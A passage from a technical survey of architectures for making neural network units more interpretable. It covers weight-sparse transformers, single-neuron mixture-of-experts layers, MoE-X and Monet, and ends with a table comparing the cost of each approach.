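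Training is harder to speed up than running the trained model. Of the six operations per parameter, the two that compute the output and the two that carry the error back can skip zero weights. The last two calculate how each weight should change, and they must include the zero weights because any of them might grow large enough to keep. Unless that step is approximated, skipping every zero weight in the other steps would still leave a third of the training operations. The researchers see much room for improvement but don't expect weight-sparse models to become as efficient as dense ones.

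They therefore also tried to use sparse models to explain existing dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with a learned map between the two before every attention block and MLP. A researcher can then change one unit in the sparse model and transfer the change to the dense model. In one test, changing a unit from "double quotation mark" to "single" made the dense model much more likely to end a string with a single mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a smaller effect.

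Each map to the sparse model works like an SAE encoder whose latents are the sparse model's activations, so this approach combines both ways of reducing polysemanticity. It can start from a trained model, as dictionary learning does, but it requires training a second transformer. Gao and colleagues suggest limiting the computation by covering only a narrow range of behaviour, such as deception. Two tests on a four-layer model are too few to show whether the sparse model's circuits match those of the dense one.

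### Experts with a single neuron

A mixture of experts makes width cheaper without removing connections, because the layer computes only the experts that its router picks. In *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, Schug (2026) takes this to its limit by making every expert a single neuron. The neurons have no activation function of their own. If the router gives neuron $i$ the weight $g_i$, the layer's output is

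$$\sum_{i\,:\,g_i\neq 0} g_i\,(w_i^{\text{in}}\cdot x)\,w_i^{\text{out}}$$

The neurons are divided into 16 groups, called channels, and the router picks eight from each, so 128 are active on every token. Scoring every neuron separately would take a lot of computation, so Schug arranges each channel's neurons in a square grid, scores only the rows and columns, and ranks each neuron by combining its row and column scores. A channel of 10,000 neurons has 100 rows and 100 columns, so it needs 200 scores instead of 10,000.

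Under the paper's rule for sizing models, a model with 4 billion parameters has an 896-dimensional residual stream and 160,000 neurons per layer, a width multiplier of about 179. Choosing and using the active neurons takes about 0.75 million multiplications per token, compared with about 4.1 million for the ordinary MLP in the comparison, which has the same residual dimension and 2,304 neurons.

Wider layers can require more computation, so designs should be compared at equal computation, as Schug did. Schug compared the new layer with two kinds of dense layer, a mixture of 16 large experts, and PEER, an earlier design that also uses single-neuron experts. Each design received the same four budgets, from $10^{17}$ to $6\times10^{18}$ operations, so a design that needed fewer operations per token could train on more text. Schug trained models of several sizes for every budget. Schug reports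 that the new layer improves perplexity and performs competitively across the budgets, which suggests that very wide layers need not worsen predictions by this measure.

Adding an activation function made the new layer worse. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, perplexity was 18.19 without an activation function and between 20.6 and 21.1 with any of three common ones. The layer can compute nonlinear functions without one because its selection of neurons depends on the input.

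Schug acknowledges that models trained with the same number of operations can take different amounts of time to train, because current hardware handles dense computation more efficiently. Inactive neurons also have to be kept in memory. At two bytes per weight, the illustrative layer with 131,072 neurons would take about 2.1 gigabytes, compared with 0.27 gigabytes for the original layer. Training the illustrative 32-layer model would take more than 60,000 times as much computation as the largest training run in the comparison, so the advantage may not last at scale.

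Whether single-neuron experts are monosemantic is still an open question. Schug studied interpretability only in a four-layer model trained on TinyStories, and looked at which sets of neurons were active together rather than what each neuron responded to. Similar sets often corresponded to similar words. The ten sets nearest to the one for "dog" included some for "bunny", "kitten" and "mouse", although one came from a sentence about a robot. The sets nearest to the one for "wore" had no obvious connection to that word.

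Schug also tested whether the sets store facts. He took a prompt such as "The turtle was", which the model might complete with "slow", and replaced the router's weights with those from a prompt about something else. This shifted the prediction moderately towards the other prompt's answer, and more when he replaced the weights at the noun than at the last word. The sets therefore affect what the model recalls, though the neurons within a set may still be mixed.

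The grid may also make it harder for neurons to specialise. In an ordinary layer, each neuron's in-vector determines when it is active. In the grid, a neuron shares its row and column scores with many others, so the router cannot select it fully independently of them. Schug found that neurons with a shared row or column tend to be active together.

### Mixtures of experts designed for interpretability

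Larger experts also provide width without much extra computation. The illustrative layer's 131,072 neurons could form 64 experts of 2,048 neurons each. If the router picks eight experts per token, the layer computes 16,384 neurons, as many as the original dense layer, and the router adds only about 0.2 per cent more parameters. The difficulty is that all 16,384 neurons may be active at once.

In MoE-X, the design of Yang and colleagues, the router chooses experts in which few neurons will be active. Counting the active neurons exactly would mean computing every expert, so the router estimates the number. It treats an expert's input weights as random draws with a known mean and spread for each input dimension. From these it calculates the expected mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the neurons' values before ReLU. The expected share of active neurons is then $\Phi(\mu/\sigma)$,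 where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $\mu$ is −1 and $\sigma$ is 1, the estimate is about 16 per cent of the neurons, or 325 in an expert with 2,048.

Adding an SAE to the narrower chess model nearly tripled its parameter count, so the two together had about as many parameters as the wide model that outscored the SAE. This comparison counts parameters, not training computation, so it doesn't contradict the illustrative example, where the SAE needs much less computation. Yang and colleagues also found that raising the width multiplier improved interpretability more than enlarging the residual stream did.

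Monet, a design by Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), also aims for monosemantic experts. Researchers can also study the neurons of ordinary mixtures of experts, as Herbst and colleagues did, which requires no extra computation to make the model interpretable. In their tests, performance varied less across concepts with these models than with dense ones.

### The costs side by side

The last column lists what each route gives up to get extra or cleaner units, and whether those units are monosemantic.

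| Route | When the cost falls | Who can pay it | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide dense layer | Training and every use | The model's developer | Computation that could have improved the model in other ways |
| SoLU with LayerNorm | Training, which is less than 1% slower | The model's developer | Almost no performance, but weak activations stay mixed |
| Wide layer with a TopK limit | Training and every use | The model's developer | Some performance, unless the layer has more neurons to make up for it |
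| Splitting neurons at a constant number of weights | A second stage of training | Anyone who can continue training the model | Most of each neuron's connections; no tests on language models |
| Weight sparsity | Training and every use, at 100 to 1,000 times the computation | Developers of small models | Most of the ability that the same computation would buy in a dense model |
| Single-neuron experts | Mainly memory, in training and use | The model's developer | Independent selection of neurons; no tests of whether each is monosemantic |
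| Larger experts | Mainly memory, in training and use | The model's developer | Control over individual neurons, since the router picks whole experts |
| Dictionary | After training, for each layer studied | Anyone with access to the model's activations | Part of the layer's activity, and assurance that latents match the model's own units |
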